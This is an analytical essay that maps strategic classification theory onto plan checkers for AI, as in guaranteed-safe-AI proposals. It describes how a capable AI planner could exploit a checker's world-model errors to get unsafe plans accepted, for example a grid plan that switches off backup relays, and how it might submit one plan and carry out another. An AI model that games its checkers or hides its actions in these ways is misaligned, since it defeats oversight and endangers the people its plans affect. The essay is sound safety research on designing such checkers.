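# Where strategic classification's assumptions fail for a single powerful AI planner

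## The strategic classification model and AI plan checking

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies decision rules people try to game. When a bank publishes its loan criteria or a school publishes its admissions criteria, applicants spend effort or money to change whatever the criteria measure. The designer wants a rule that still sorts people correctly after those changes. Computer scientists have studied the problem for more than a decade. They have efficient methods for some versions and strong evidence that no efficient method exists for others.

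In some proposals for safe AI, an AI system (the *planner*) writes a plan, say for balancing the load on a power grid. A fixed procedure (the *checker*) works out what the plan would do, compares that with a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and accepts or rejects the plan. A planner that tries to get its plans accepted is in much the same position as the loan applicant. But the theorems about applicants may not hold for a single very capable planner, because they rest on assumptions about who the applicants are and what they can do that may not fit it.

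### The game between Jury and Contestant

The usual model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which starts from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do better in school. An admissions office could use the number of books as a predictor, but books are cheap, and parents who hear of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. The number then predicts very little.

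The model has two players. Jury designs a classification rule, and Contestant represents the people it classifies. Each person has true features x and a true label h(x), which is +1 if the person is qualified and −1 otherwise. A probability distribution D describes how common each set of features is. The *manipulation cost* c(x, y) is the cost to a person with features x of presenting features y instead.

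1. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every set of features that anyone could present.
2. Contestant, who knows f, moves from x to the point y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Write Δ(x) for that point.
3. Jury's payoff is the probability, for a person picked at random from D, that f(Δ(x)) equals h(x).

The third step compares the decision on the presented features with the label of the original features. Buying books does not make a child a better student, so if an unqualified applicant gets in that way, Jury has made a mistake. A rule's *strategic error* is the share of cases it gets wrong after people have responded to it.

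In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits to a rule first and the other side then responds. The responding side's *best response* is the move that benefits it most. Jury cannot adjust f after seeing what people present, so she has to build everything she knows about gaming into it beforehand. In the simplest version of the game she knows h, D and c, while in a more realistic version she knows only the cost function c and learns about h and D from labelled examples, meaning people whose true features and true label she can see.

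The labels are +1 and −1, so being accepted rather than rejected is worth exactly 2 to Contestant. If staying put is free, a person whom the rule already accepts has no reason to move. A person whom it rejects moves to the lowest-cost accepted point if the cost is below 2. At a cost of exactly 2 the move brings no gain, and Hardt and colleagues assume that the person then stays. The threshold is 2 only because of how they number the labels, and only the cost relative to the value of acceptance matters. All the points that a person can present for less than that value make up the person's *reachable set*, and a published rule in effect accepts everyone whose reachable set contains an accepted point.

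### Moving the pass mark

Suppose true scores run from 0 to 100, candidates above 50 are qualified, passing is worth 2, and raising the presented score costs 0.1 per point. A candidate can then gain by raising their score by anything less than 20 points if that lets them pass. With a pass mark of 50, everyone with a true score above 30 passes. If true scores are spread evenly, the unqualified candidates between 30 and 50 make up 20% of the total, which is the strategic error.

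Now Jury raises the mark to 70. A candidate with a true score of 51 spends 1.9 to climb 19 points and passes. A candidate at 50 would have to spend the full 2, so they stay where they are, as does everyone below them. The rule therefore accepts exactly the people with true scores above 50, and the strategic error falls to zero.

The correction burdens qualified people, because everyone between 50 and 70 must now inflate a score that was already good enough. If scores are spread evenly, this has an average cost of 1. The new mark is also right only if inflating a score really costs 0.1 per point.

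### What Jury can and cannot achieve

Jury has a perfect rule in this example, but often no such rule exists. Suppose the costs stay the same, candidates can lower their scores for free, and the qualified candidates are those who score between 40 and 60, as for a course pitched at the middle of the range. Strong candidates can always lower their scores, so any rule that lets somebody in also lets in everybody with a higher score. If scores are evenly spread, Jury does best by rejecting everyone, which is the correct decision 80% of the time. Hardt and colleagues call this best attainable payoff the *strategic maximum* and measure every method against it, so a method can be near-optimal in their sense and still make many mistakes.

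Books and test scores share a useful property: each position has a price of its own, and moving up costs the difference. A cost function is *separable* if c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where c₂ prices the position that a person presents and c₁ the position that the person starts from. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of fifty books, and going down costs nothing. (The definition also requires that everyone have at least one free option, so that nobody has to pay just to take part.)

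Separable costs reduce the problem to one dimension. A person at x can get in when some accepted point y satisfies c₂(y) − c₁(x) < 2, and if any accepted point satisfies this, the one with the lowest c₂ does. So Jury can replace any rule with a threshold on c₂ without losing accuracy. She can easily find a good threshold by trying each one that would treat her labelled examples differently. For each threshold, she counts the errors, assuming that everyone who can reach it at a cost below 2 will do so, and she publishes the one with the fewest. In the pass-mark example, c₂ is a tenth of the score and the right cut-off among true scores is c₂ = 5, so the published threshold is 5 + 2 = 7, which is the pass mark of 70.

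The main theorem of Hardt and colleagues is that, given enough examples, this procedure very probably comes within any chosen margin of the strategic maximum in polynomial time. The result holds even when h is computationally hard to learn, since Jury never needs more than a threshold. For a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem's condition works out at about 400,000 labelled examples, though this is a worst-case figure and fewer will often do. Hardt and colleagues also tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a malicious link to get past the filter defeats the message's purpose. The method did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right.

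The problem is harder when costs are not separable. Hardt and colleagues extend their method to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, but the running time grows like the number of examples raised to the power k. Every cost function on a finite set has this form, but k can be as large as the square of the number of points, so the method can be impractically slow. They also prove that it is NP-hard to compute the strategic maximum to within a margin that shrinks as the population grows, so no polynomial-time method can do it unless P = NP. This holds even if the costs behave like distances (they are symmetric, and going through a third point never costs less than going directly), every point is equally likely, and Jury knows every true label. The theorem leaves open whether some fast method could always get within a fixed margin, such as five percentage points.

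The NP-hardness theorem concerns computing time, but a more recent result concerns data. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives a class of rules that becomes impossible to learn from examples, in the standard statistical sense, once people respond strategically, even though the class and the costs are both combinatorially simple. This cannot happen with separable costs, because the groups of people that different rules end up accepting are then nested one inside another, and nested groups are among the easiest to learn. The theory's positive results therefore depend heavily on the structure of the costs, more than on how complicated the truth is.

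### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposals that resemble this game are called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term for approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety. They argue that testing alone cannot provide this guarantee, because testers may miss faults. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They say such a guarantee needs three parts.

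The first is a *world model*, a mathematical description that predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would give. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Human behaviour is difficult to capture in any of these, since an accurate model of it would itself be something like a general AI. One workaround is to have the model list a set of possible human actions, without probabilities, and to require that the plan be safe for each of them.

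The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Engineers routinely write such statements for narrow properties, such as a drone staying inside a safe region, but nobody knows how to write one for "never give harmful advice". One option is to use a proxy that is easier to define, but a proxy that tracks our judgement of harm in normal situations may stop doing so when a system optimises against the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues identify this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues start from the same law. Another option is a deliberately cautious specification, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary for it, and so rejects some harmless plans.

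Finally, a *verifier* produces evidence that the AI system, or a particular output of it, satisfies the specification according to the world model. The evidence can range from ad hoc tests to a formal proof, and weaker guarantees may only bound the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe eleven levels, of which only the top three give strong guarantees. Even the lowest of those three requires knowing how much of the system's possible behaviour the verifier has yet to cover. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check a finished one. The planner can therefore search for a proof and submit it with its plan, and the proof can be checked without trusting the planner.

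The design for a self-driving car shows how the parts fit together. The world model is a set of traffic scenarios, with models of other road users, the weather and the car's own components. The specification is a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions are about to fail, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of rules.

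Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not depend on understanding the AI system, which can remain a black box if the world model and the verifier establish that its output meets the specification. This makes the scheme attractive for very capable systems. It also gives the scheme the form of a Stackelberg game, in which the checker (world model, specification and verifier together) is in place first and the planner then chooses what to write.

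A plan checker makes a *false acceptance* when it approves an unsafe plan and a *false rejection* when it rejects a safe one. A *sound* checker makes no false acceptances, though it may make many false rejections. A correct proof gives soundness relative to the world model and the specification. For the checker to be sound in the actual world, the model and specification must also be correct, or wrong only in ways that make the checker more cautious.

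### The state of the research in 2026

Much of the public money for this work comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the paper above. The programme's original aim was close to the plan-checking scheme. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* announced that the programme would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. The hope was to provide guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

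The programme has since moved away from that aim. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why it had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities such a team would have built would soon arrive anyway. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

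The programme now has £59 million in funding and runs until the end of 2027, with cybersecurity as its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA cancelled a planned call for applications in systems that combine software with physical processes. It says this was because events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and a safer way to deploy such AI reduces risk much less if everyone can also deploy it unsafely. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's theory teams are to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. Some of these projects have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on learning-theoretic AI safety,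 and others are still active, such as Alessandro Abate's at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

The verifier is the part that has advanced the most. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. According to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically turned existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude also found hundreds of bugs.

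This is impressive progress, but compiled code is a favourable case. The world model is essentially a description of what each processor instruction does, and the specification is that the program makes no memory errors. Nobody has anything comparable for a plan that acts on people or markets. Ammann argues that as machines take over proving at scale, people are left having to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. A planner could look for a way past the checker in those same specifications and assumptions.

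### Matching the two settings

The parts of the two settings correspond fairly well, but the "true features" of a plan are harder to identify than those of an applicant, who has them whether or not anyone asks. A reasonable first candidate is the plan that the planner would have written if nobody were checking. The last column of the table gives the assumption behind each part of the theory.

| Part | Strategic classification | Checking an AI's plans | Assumption to test |
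|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule sees | Features y, which a person presents in place of the true x | The plan that the planner submits | Agents misreport: the true label belongs to x, and moving to y does not change it |
| Price of a move | The manipulation cost c(x, y) | Whatever the planner loses by altering its plan | The designer knows the costs, and they are high enough to keep reachable sets small |
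| Who responds | Many people, described by a distribution D | One capable planner | Agents differ, and each accounts for a small part of the result |
| How they respond | The exact best response to f | The most useful plan that the planner can get past the checker | The agent finds the best accepted point, wherever it lies |
| What the designer wants | The highest share of correct decisions | No catastrophic false acceptance | Average accuracy is the right goal, and both kinds of mistake count equally |
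| How often they play | Once in the basic model, many rounds in later ones | Many submissions, including revised versions of rejected plans | The designer can observe responses, survive the mistakes and improve the rule |

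## What manipulation means when the submitted plan is the one carried out

In Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury has to judge people as they were before they responded to her rule. Even a rule that matches the truth can therefore misjudge people once they respond to it, as the pass mark of 50 did.

The grid operator carries out the plan that was submitted, not the one the planner would have written if nobody were checking. If the planner removes a dangerous step to get its plan accepted, the plan is safer, and its label should change too. The checker should therefore judge the submitted plan rather than the unchecked one, even though the unchecked plan seemed a reasonable stand-in for an applicant's true features. A checker that accepted exactly the safe plans could not be gamed, since the only way to pass it would be to submit a safe plan. Real checkers make mistakes, and gaming a checker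 means exploiting its mistakes.

### Gaming and improvement

People can also change for real, and a good rule may encourage them to. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. A student has a fixed amount of time to divide between studying, which raises both scores, cheating on the test and copying homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Cheating raises the test score faster than studying does, and copying raises the homework score faster, but raising both scores by 2 points takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. A teacher who weights the two scores suitably can therefore get the student to spend all the time studying. If an hour of studying added only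 1 point to each score, the student could gain the same points with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores would get the student to study at all.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can encourage a kind of effort only if the agent cannot get equally good features from a smaller amount of other effort. This limit exists because the evaluator cannot see the effort, so she cannot directly reward the kind she wants. A plan checker has one advantage over the teacher because it can read the whole plan, but it still has to predict what the plan will do.

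*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement, which changes the true outcome, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. Suppose a company screens software engineers by their open-source contributions. If contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute more become better engineers. But if skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their predicted skill this way without getting any better. Either case can produce the same data. Miller and colleagues prove that any method that could always find a rule that encourages improvement, when one exists, could also determine which variables cause which. Observational data can't settle that in general.

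A checker's world model also needs this causal knowledge. A model fitted to records of past operations may have learned which features usually accompany safe plans without learning what makes those plans safe. The planner could then add those features to a dangerous plan.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) models a setting where an unobserved factor can tip the outcome either way for people whose features fall in an ambiguous region. If this region is bounded and people are willing to make the effort to move out of it, a demanding enough rule that uses only causal features makes no errors after people respond, even if they become willing to make much more effort. This is attractive when the agent may be very powerful, but the designer has to know which features are causal and where the ambiguous region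 ends.

### Letting the label move with the plan

One way to apply the theory to plans is to treat the submitted plan as the features and let the label change with it. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of counting errors. Here x is the original features, x′ is the features after the response, and y(·) is the true label.

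- Strategic error is the probability that f(x′) differs from y(x).
- Improvement error is the probability that f(x′) differs from y(x′).

Suppose the candidates in the pass-mark example raise their scores by studying. With a pass mark of 51, everyone above 31 studies enough to reach 51 and deserves to pass, so the improvement error is zero. The error is also zero with a mark of 70, but the candidates between 31 and 50 then give up. A mark of 51 would have led them to become qualified, so the higher mark that helped Jury before is now needlessly strict. Shrivastava and colleagues prove a similar result when the chance of being qualified rises gradually with the score. The best mark then lies between the one that ignores strategic behaviour and the one that treats all of it as gaming.

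But a pass mark of exactly 50 would be a bad mistake. Candidates who study to pass stop at the lowest passing score, and only candidates above 50 are qualified. A fifth of all candidates would therefore score exactly 50, the only score at which the rule passes unqualified candidates.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. People are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those in the middle half are qualified, except at a single unknown point b. People in the middle half cannot move, while everyone else can move anywhere. A rule that accepts the whole middle half is wrong only at b, which has probability zero, so its ordinary error is zero. But if everyone outside the middle half moves to b, the rule wrongly accepts half the population. No finite set of examples reveals where b is, and the paper shows that no learner can guarantee an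 expected error below 25%.

That limit also counts false rejections. A designer who cares only about false acceptances can accept just the points she has seen to be good. Attias and colleagues prove that such cautious rules can do very well. Their main method picks the smallest rule in a class that accepts every positive example. It works when the class is *intersection-closed*, meaning that the overlap of rules in the class is also in the class, as the overlap of two rectangles is a rectangle. The true rule also accepts every positive example, so the smallest such rule must lie inside it.

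The method therefore makes no false acceptances, however unrepresentative the examples are. Chance affects only the false rejections. To keep these below a share ε of the population with probability 1 − δ, the method needs a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d measures how rich the class is. Sometimes the error falls to zero, because qualified people whom the rule would have rejected can move to a point it accepts. In experiments on three real datasets and a synthetic one, models trained to avoid false acceptances often started with more errors than standard models, but their errors fell faster as people became able to improve.

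This is encouraging for plan checking, but the proof assumes that every label is correct and that the true rule belongs to the class. If the safe plans do not form a rectangle, the smallest rectangle around the known safe ones may include unsafe plans. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, note that an example labeled positive may be unsafe when labels are noisy. They also find the exact condition under which a learner that must choose a rule from the class can always succeed when people improve. This condition is only slightly weaker than the one for learning with no false positives, so avoiding false positives seems nearly necessary here.

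Letting people change their features freely can help when their true labels change too. Suppose half the population is qualified and anyone can freely present any features. If people's labels stay the same when they change their features, the error is at least one half. But if the labels change with the features, Jury can accept only one set of features that she knows to be good. Everyone then adopts it, and the error is zero. A checker that accepted only one well-vetted plan would be safe for the same reason, but it would not be very useful.

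*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies how much usefulness such arrangements can preserve. An agent examines n possible solutions and proposes one, which a principal accepts or rejects after seeing its true value to her. If she accepts only proposals that meet a suitable minimum value, she gets on average at least half of what she would have got by examining n solutions herself. She can do this without knowing what the agent wants, but she must judge the proposal's value correctly, and it is in doubt whether a plan checker can.

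Some of the original theory no longer applies when responding can change a person's true label. Finding Jury's best rule was NP-hard for general costs, but now, if she knows the true rule, she can publish it and make no errors. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) defines a *strategic VC dimension*, which measures how varied a class of rules is after people have responded, and proves that learning is possible whenever it is finite. Attias and colleagues give a case where this dimension is at most 4 but no learner can guarantee an expected error below 1/16 when labels can change. This happens because people who were qualified can become unqualified by responding, like a runner who trains for strength and loses endurance. Similarly, if the checker wrongly rejects a planner's safe plan, the planner might revise it into an unsafe one that passes.

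### Treating the real consequences as hidden

The theory can also apply if we treat the gap between truth and appearance as the gap between a plan's real consequences and its predicted ones. The checker cannot see the real consequences in advance, so it relies on the world model's predictions. The real consequences correspond to an applicant's true situation, and the predictions correspond to the application form. The planner games the checker by finding a plan whose predicted consequences are better than its real ones.

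Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, study a general version of this problem. Each agent has a private *type* and can pass for some other types but not all. For example, someone who is unemployed and in debt cannot easily pass for a wealthy person with a secure job. Zhang and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if every type can pass for every other, because every agent would then claim whichever type gets the best result. Which plans can pass for others depends on the world model's errors. If the model is exactly right, no plan can pass for another. If it errs only on the side of caution, a safe plan may look dangerous, but never the reverse.

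Suppose a power line is safe up to 90% of its capacity, and the world model may underestimate the peak load by up to 10 percentage points. The model could then predict 90% for a plan that reaches 100%, so the checker should accept only predictions of 80% or less. This is the same correction as raising the pass mark from 50 to 70, with a bound on the model's error in place of the manipulation cost. It also has the same drawback, since the checker would reject a safe plan that reaches 90% and is correctly predicted to do so.

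The example also violates the *revelation principle*, under which a designer loses nothing by considering only rules that make honesty the best policy. To accept 90% plans without accepting 100% plans, the checker must rely on the 90% plans looking better than they are. Zhang and colleagues explain that in their setting the principle holds only when misreporting is transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Here a 100% plan can pass for a 90% plan, and a 90% plan for an 80% plan, but a 100% plan cannot pass for an 80% plan. Zhang and colleagues also prove that finding the best rule without the revelation principle is NP-hard, even if the only decisions are to accept or reject and everyone wants to be accepted.

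This theory fits imperfectly because its agents do not choose their types. A planner chooses both the real consequences of its plan and how they look, so there is no fixed distribution of types to average over. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) also separates private information from hidden action, and its revelation principle applies only to private information. A planner that submitted one plan and carried out another would be taking a hidden action, which neither way of applying the theory covers.

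| | The label moves with the plan | The real consequences are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | The plan | The predicted consequences |
| What gaming means | Submitting an unsafe plan that the checker wrongly accepts | Finding a plan that looks better than it is |
| What carries over | Cautious rules with no false acceptances (Attias and colleagues); half the ideal value from a minimum standard (Kleinberg and Kleinberg) | Raising the bar by the largest possible misreport (Hardt and colleagues); the difficulty of finding the best rule (Zhang and colleagues) |
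| What is lost | The original measure of Jury's success; learnability from a finite strategic VC dimension | The revelation principle, unless misreporting is transitive; results that average over a distribution of types |

### When a checker rules out harm

Both approaches lead to the same condition for safety. We assume that the operator carries out accepted plans exactly as written and does nothing when the checker rejects a plan, and that doing nothing is safe. The checker then guarantees that no harm occurs, whatever the planner wants, if and only if it rejects every unsafe plan the planner could submit.

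To see why, suppose first that the checker accepts only safe plans. Then, whatever the planner submits, the operator either carries out a safe plan or does nothing. Now suppose the checker accepts some unsafe plan p. The planner could want anything, so it might value p more than every other plan. It would then submit p, and the operator would carry it out.

The first half of this argument would work for a planner of any intelligence with any goals, which makes soundness attractive for systems more capable than their designers. It concerns only the plans the planner could submit, so high manipulation costs could help by shrinking that set. Because the operator must follow the plan as written, a plan that says "then do whatever the planner advises" is safe only if every piece of advice the planner might give is safe. The argument does not show how to build a sound checker, which is much harder.

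The second half shows only that some possible planner would cause harm. A particular planner would do so only if it prefers some wrongly accepted plan to every safe plan the checker accepts, and finds that plan. It doesn't have to want to hurt anyone, since it might prefer the unsafe plan just because it uses slightly fewer resources.

### Why tie-breaking matters

In the original game, it makes no difference which accepted point a person moves to. Acceptance is worth 2 wherever they end up, and Jury compares the decision with a label fixed beforehand. Hardt and colleagues can therefore let Contestant choose freely among accepted points with the same payoff. But one accepted plan may be safe and another unsafe, so the choice between them can decide whether anyone is harmed.

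Assumptions about ties can then determine the results. Zhang and colleagues follow the convention that indifferent agents report honestly. Attias and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that people who could move to several accepted points choose a wrongly accepted one if they can. In their example with the unknown point b, this assumption makes the rule wrong about half the population. If people avoided b, the same rule would make almost no errors. Sharma and Sun show that the pessimistic assumption is equivalent to a preference, such as valuing a move to a wrongly accepted point at 2/3 and a move to a correctly accepted one at 1/3. A planner probably has preferences among accepted plans, since it cares about what happens as well as about acceptance.

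Suppose a planner for a power grid can submit five plans. The world model leaves out the backup relays, so the checker misses the danger in plan 3. The model also cannot predict how factories will respond to payments, so the checker rejects plan 5.

| Plan | Value to the planner | Safe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep lines below 70% of capacity | 3 | Yes | Accept |
| 2. Keep lines below 80% of capacity | 6 | Yes | Accept |
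| 3. Plan 1, with the backup relays switched off to save money | 6 | No | Accept |
| 4. Run lines at up to 110% of capacity | 9 | No | Reject |
| 5. Pay factories to use power at night | 8 | Yes | Reject |

Without a checker, the planner would submit plan 4. With this checker, plans 2 and 3 are tied as the planner's best options, and the tie-break decides whether the grid is safe. The original theory would count either choice as an error, because the planner started from an unsafe plan. But if the planner submits plan 2, the checker has succeeded, because the plan carried out is safe.

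If switching off the relays saved a little more, so that plan 3 was worth 7, the planner would submit plan 3. If it saved a little less, so that plan 3 was worth 5, the planner would submit plan 2, and the checker's mistake would do no harm. But if the operator then lowered the limit on every line to 70% as a precaution, the checker would reject plan 2. The planner would switch to plan 3, and the stricter rule would have made the grid less safe.

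*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) finds the same effect in rules for people. Its algorithm starts with a list of all the criteria that a school or bank might use. It repeatedly removes any criterion that is the easiest one for some person to meet but would leave that person unqualified. The final list gives the most true positives possible with no false positives. It may still contain criteria that some people could meet without being qualified, but those people have an easier option that does make them qualified. Ahmadi and colleagues remark that removing more criteria can bring false positives back.

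Accepting more plans can also help. If the checker accepted plan 5, which is worth 8 to the planner, the planner would choose it over plan 3 even if plan 3 was worth 7. This works only if the operator knows the planner's values well enough to be sure that the planner prefers plan 5. Rejecting plan 3 works whatever the planner's values are, and rejecting more plans after that cannot make the checker unsound.

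## Manipulation costs that are unknown or close to zero

The pass mark of 70 worked because Jury knew that raising a score cost 0.1 per point, and because the corrected mark was still within the scale. A plan checker may have neither advantage. An AI system can rewrite a plan in seconds, and nobody knows the cost of each change it might make.

### Why high stakes act like low costs

Because only the ratio of gain to cost matters, raising the gain has the same effect as lowering the cost. If passing in the pass-mark example became worth 20 instead of 2, candidates could climb 200 points instead of 20, just as if the cost had fallen to 0.01 per point. A checker that guards something very valuable is therefore as vulnerable to manipulation as one that checks plans that cost almost nothing to alter. Hardt and colleagues use this equivalence in their experiments, where they vary the amount of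 gaming by rescaling the costs and keep the value of acceptance at 2.

The shape of the cost function determines how quickly the reachable set grows with the stakes. If the cost is the square of the distance, a gain four times as large only doubles the reach. But if moving r points costs ln(1 + r), each further point adds less cost than the last, so a gain of 2 justifies moving up to about 6 points and a gain of 4 justifies moving up to about 54.

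Suppose that passing is still worth 2, scores are evenly spread, and the cost per point falls. At 0.04 per point, it is worthwhile for a candidate to raise their score by anything less than 50 points to pass, so Jury must set the mark at 100, the top of the scale, to sort everyone correctly. At 0.03, even a mark of 100 passes everyone with a true score above 33 and misclassifies about 17% of candidates. At 0.02, it passes almost everyone, which is no more accurate than rejecting everyone.

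If people can change their features at no cost, no decision rule can separate two points that people can move between, because accepting either point lets in everyone who starts at either one.

Something like this has happened in online hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a bid and a short written proposal. Before language models, a proposal tailored to the job was a sign of effort. Improving the tailoring by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulate the earlier market without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

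*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the effect of giving some workers on the same platform an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers began to rely more on work histories, which are harder to produce on demand.

### Small errors about the cost

Low manipulation costs would do less harm if Jury knew them exactly and scores had no upper limit. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) proves this for linear rules, which add up weighted features and accept anyone whose total reaches a threshold. If Jury knows how far people can raise their totals, it can raise the threshold by the same amount and be exactly as accurate as if nobody gamed the rule.

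At a cost of 0.01 per point, candidates can climb 200 points, so Jury would set a mark of 250. But if the true cost is 0.009, she wrongly passes 22% of candidates. At a cost of 0.1, the same 10% mistake would wrongly pass only 2%. Reach is the gain divided by the cost, so when the cost is close to zero, a tiny error in the cost causes a large error in the reach.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study a designer who must commit to one rule and cannot adjust it after seeing how people respond. In their model, a *cost matrix* determines how expensive it is to move in each direction. They show that any error in this matrix can be disastrous. For any two different cost matrices, with costs c₁ and c₂, and any ε between 0 and ½, there is a population with the following properties:

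- For each cost, some rule makes no errors when people respond under that cost.
- Every rule that is perfect under c₁ has an error of ε under c₂, and every rule that is perfect under c₂ has an error of 1 − ε under c₁.

(The published theorem has c₂ in place of the final c₁. That must be a misprint, since the same rule would be both perfect and wrong under c₂, and the proof supports the version given here.)

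In the pass-mark example, suppose 10% of candidates are qualified and have a true score of 51, while the other 90% have a true score of 49. If raising a score by one point costs 0.1, a pass mark of 70 separates the two groups perfectly. But if a point really costs 0.08, the candidates at 49 can climb almost 25 points, so everybody passes and Jury is wrong about 90% of them. If it really costs 0.125, the candidates at 51 can't climb more than 16 points, so nobody passes and she is wrong about 10%. If the two true scores were 49.9 and 50.1, a 1% error in the cost would cause the same failures.

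Few real populations are so awkward. If scores were evenly spread, the same two mistakes would make Jury wrong about 5% and 4% of candidates. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore also consider a more natural case, in which qualified and unqualified people are equally common and the features of each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let m be the distance from the centre of each group to the best boundary between them, and let e be the distance by which the wrong cost displaces the boundary. The extra error is then

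Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If m = 2σ, the best rule has an error of 2.3%. Displacing the boundary by σ raises this to 8%, displacing it by 2σ raises it to 25%, and displacing it by 4σ raises it to 49%, which is hardly better than guessing. In the examples that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot, misjudging every cost by the same proportion does more harm as the number of features grows. This is discouraging for plan checking, because a plan may have a great many features.

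### When it helps to guess low

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that assuming changes cost less than they probably do can also fail. Some movement helps the designer, because a qualified person whom the rule would wrongly reject can correct the mistake by moving. If the designer assumes too low a cost, she may set the bar too high for that person to reach. This happened to the candidates at 51 when Jury assumed a cost of 0.1 and the true cost was 0.125.

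However, all of these mistakes are false rejections. In the proof of the theorem, too, the rule designed for lower manipulation costs errs only by rejecting qualified people. In the normal case with m = 2σ, a designer who is too cautious by 2σ rejects half of the qualified people, but the share of unqualified people she accepts falls from 2.3% to about 0.003%. If she is too lenient by 2σ, she accepts half of the unqualified people. The total error is 25% in both cases, so they are equally bad if only total error counts. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes more generally that strategic behaviour harms the learner only when the person is unqualified.

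Cautious guesses about costs can still work for a checker if only false acceptances matter. Suppose its designer has a lower bound on the cost of every change and an upper bound on the value of acceptance to the planner. The set of plans she calculates from these bounds then includes every plan the planner can profitably submit, so a checker that accepts no unsafe plan in the set is safe against all of them. The designer doesn't need to know the true costs, but she does need to rule out every unsafe plan in the set, because a stricter checker can still be less safe, as the 70% limit on power lines was.

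This caution leads to false rejections. If Jury's lower bound is 0.04 per point and the true cost is 0.1, she sets the mark at 100, only candidates above 80 pass, and 60% of the qualified candidates fail. If her lower bound is below 0.04, she can't be certain that any mark on the scale will keep out unqualified candidates. A bound very close to zero is therefore easy to defend but almost useless for setting the mark.

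### Preparing for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's solution keeps accuracy as the goal. The designer specifies a set of costs that she is confident contains the true one, with a lower and an upper limit for each direction. She then looks for the *minimax* rule, which has the best worst-case performance over that set.

1. For the current rule, the algorithm finds the cost in the set that does the most damage. This is easier than it sounds, because a cost affects a linear rule only through the largest increase in the total that people can afford.
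2. It adjusts the rule's weights to do better against that cost.
3. It repeats these steps and keeps the best rule it has found.

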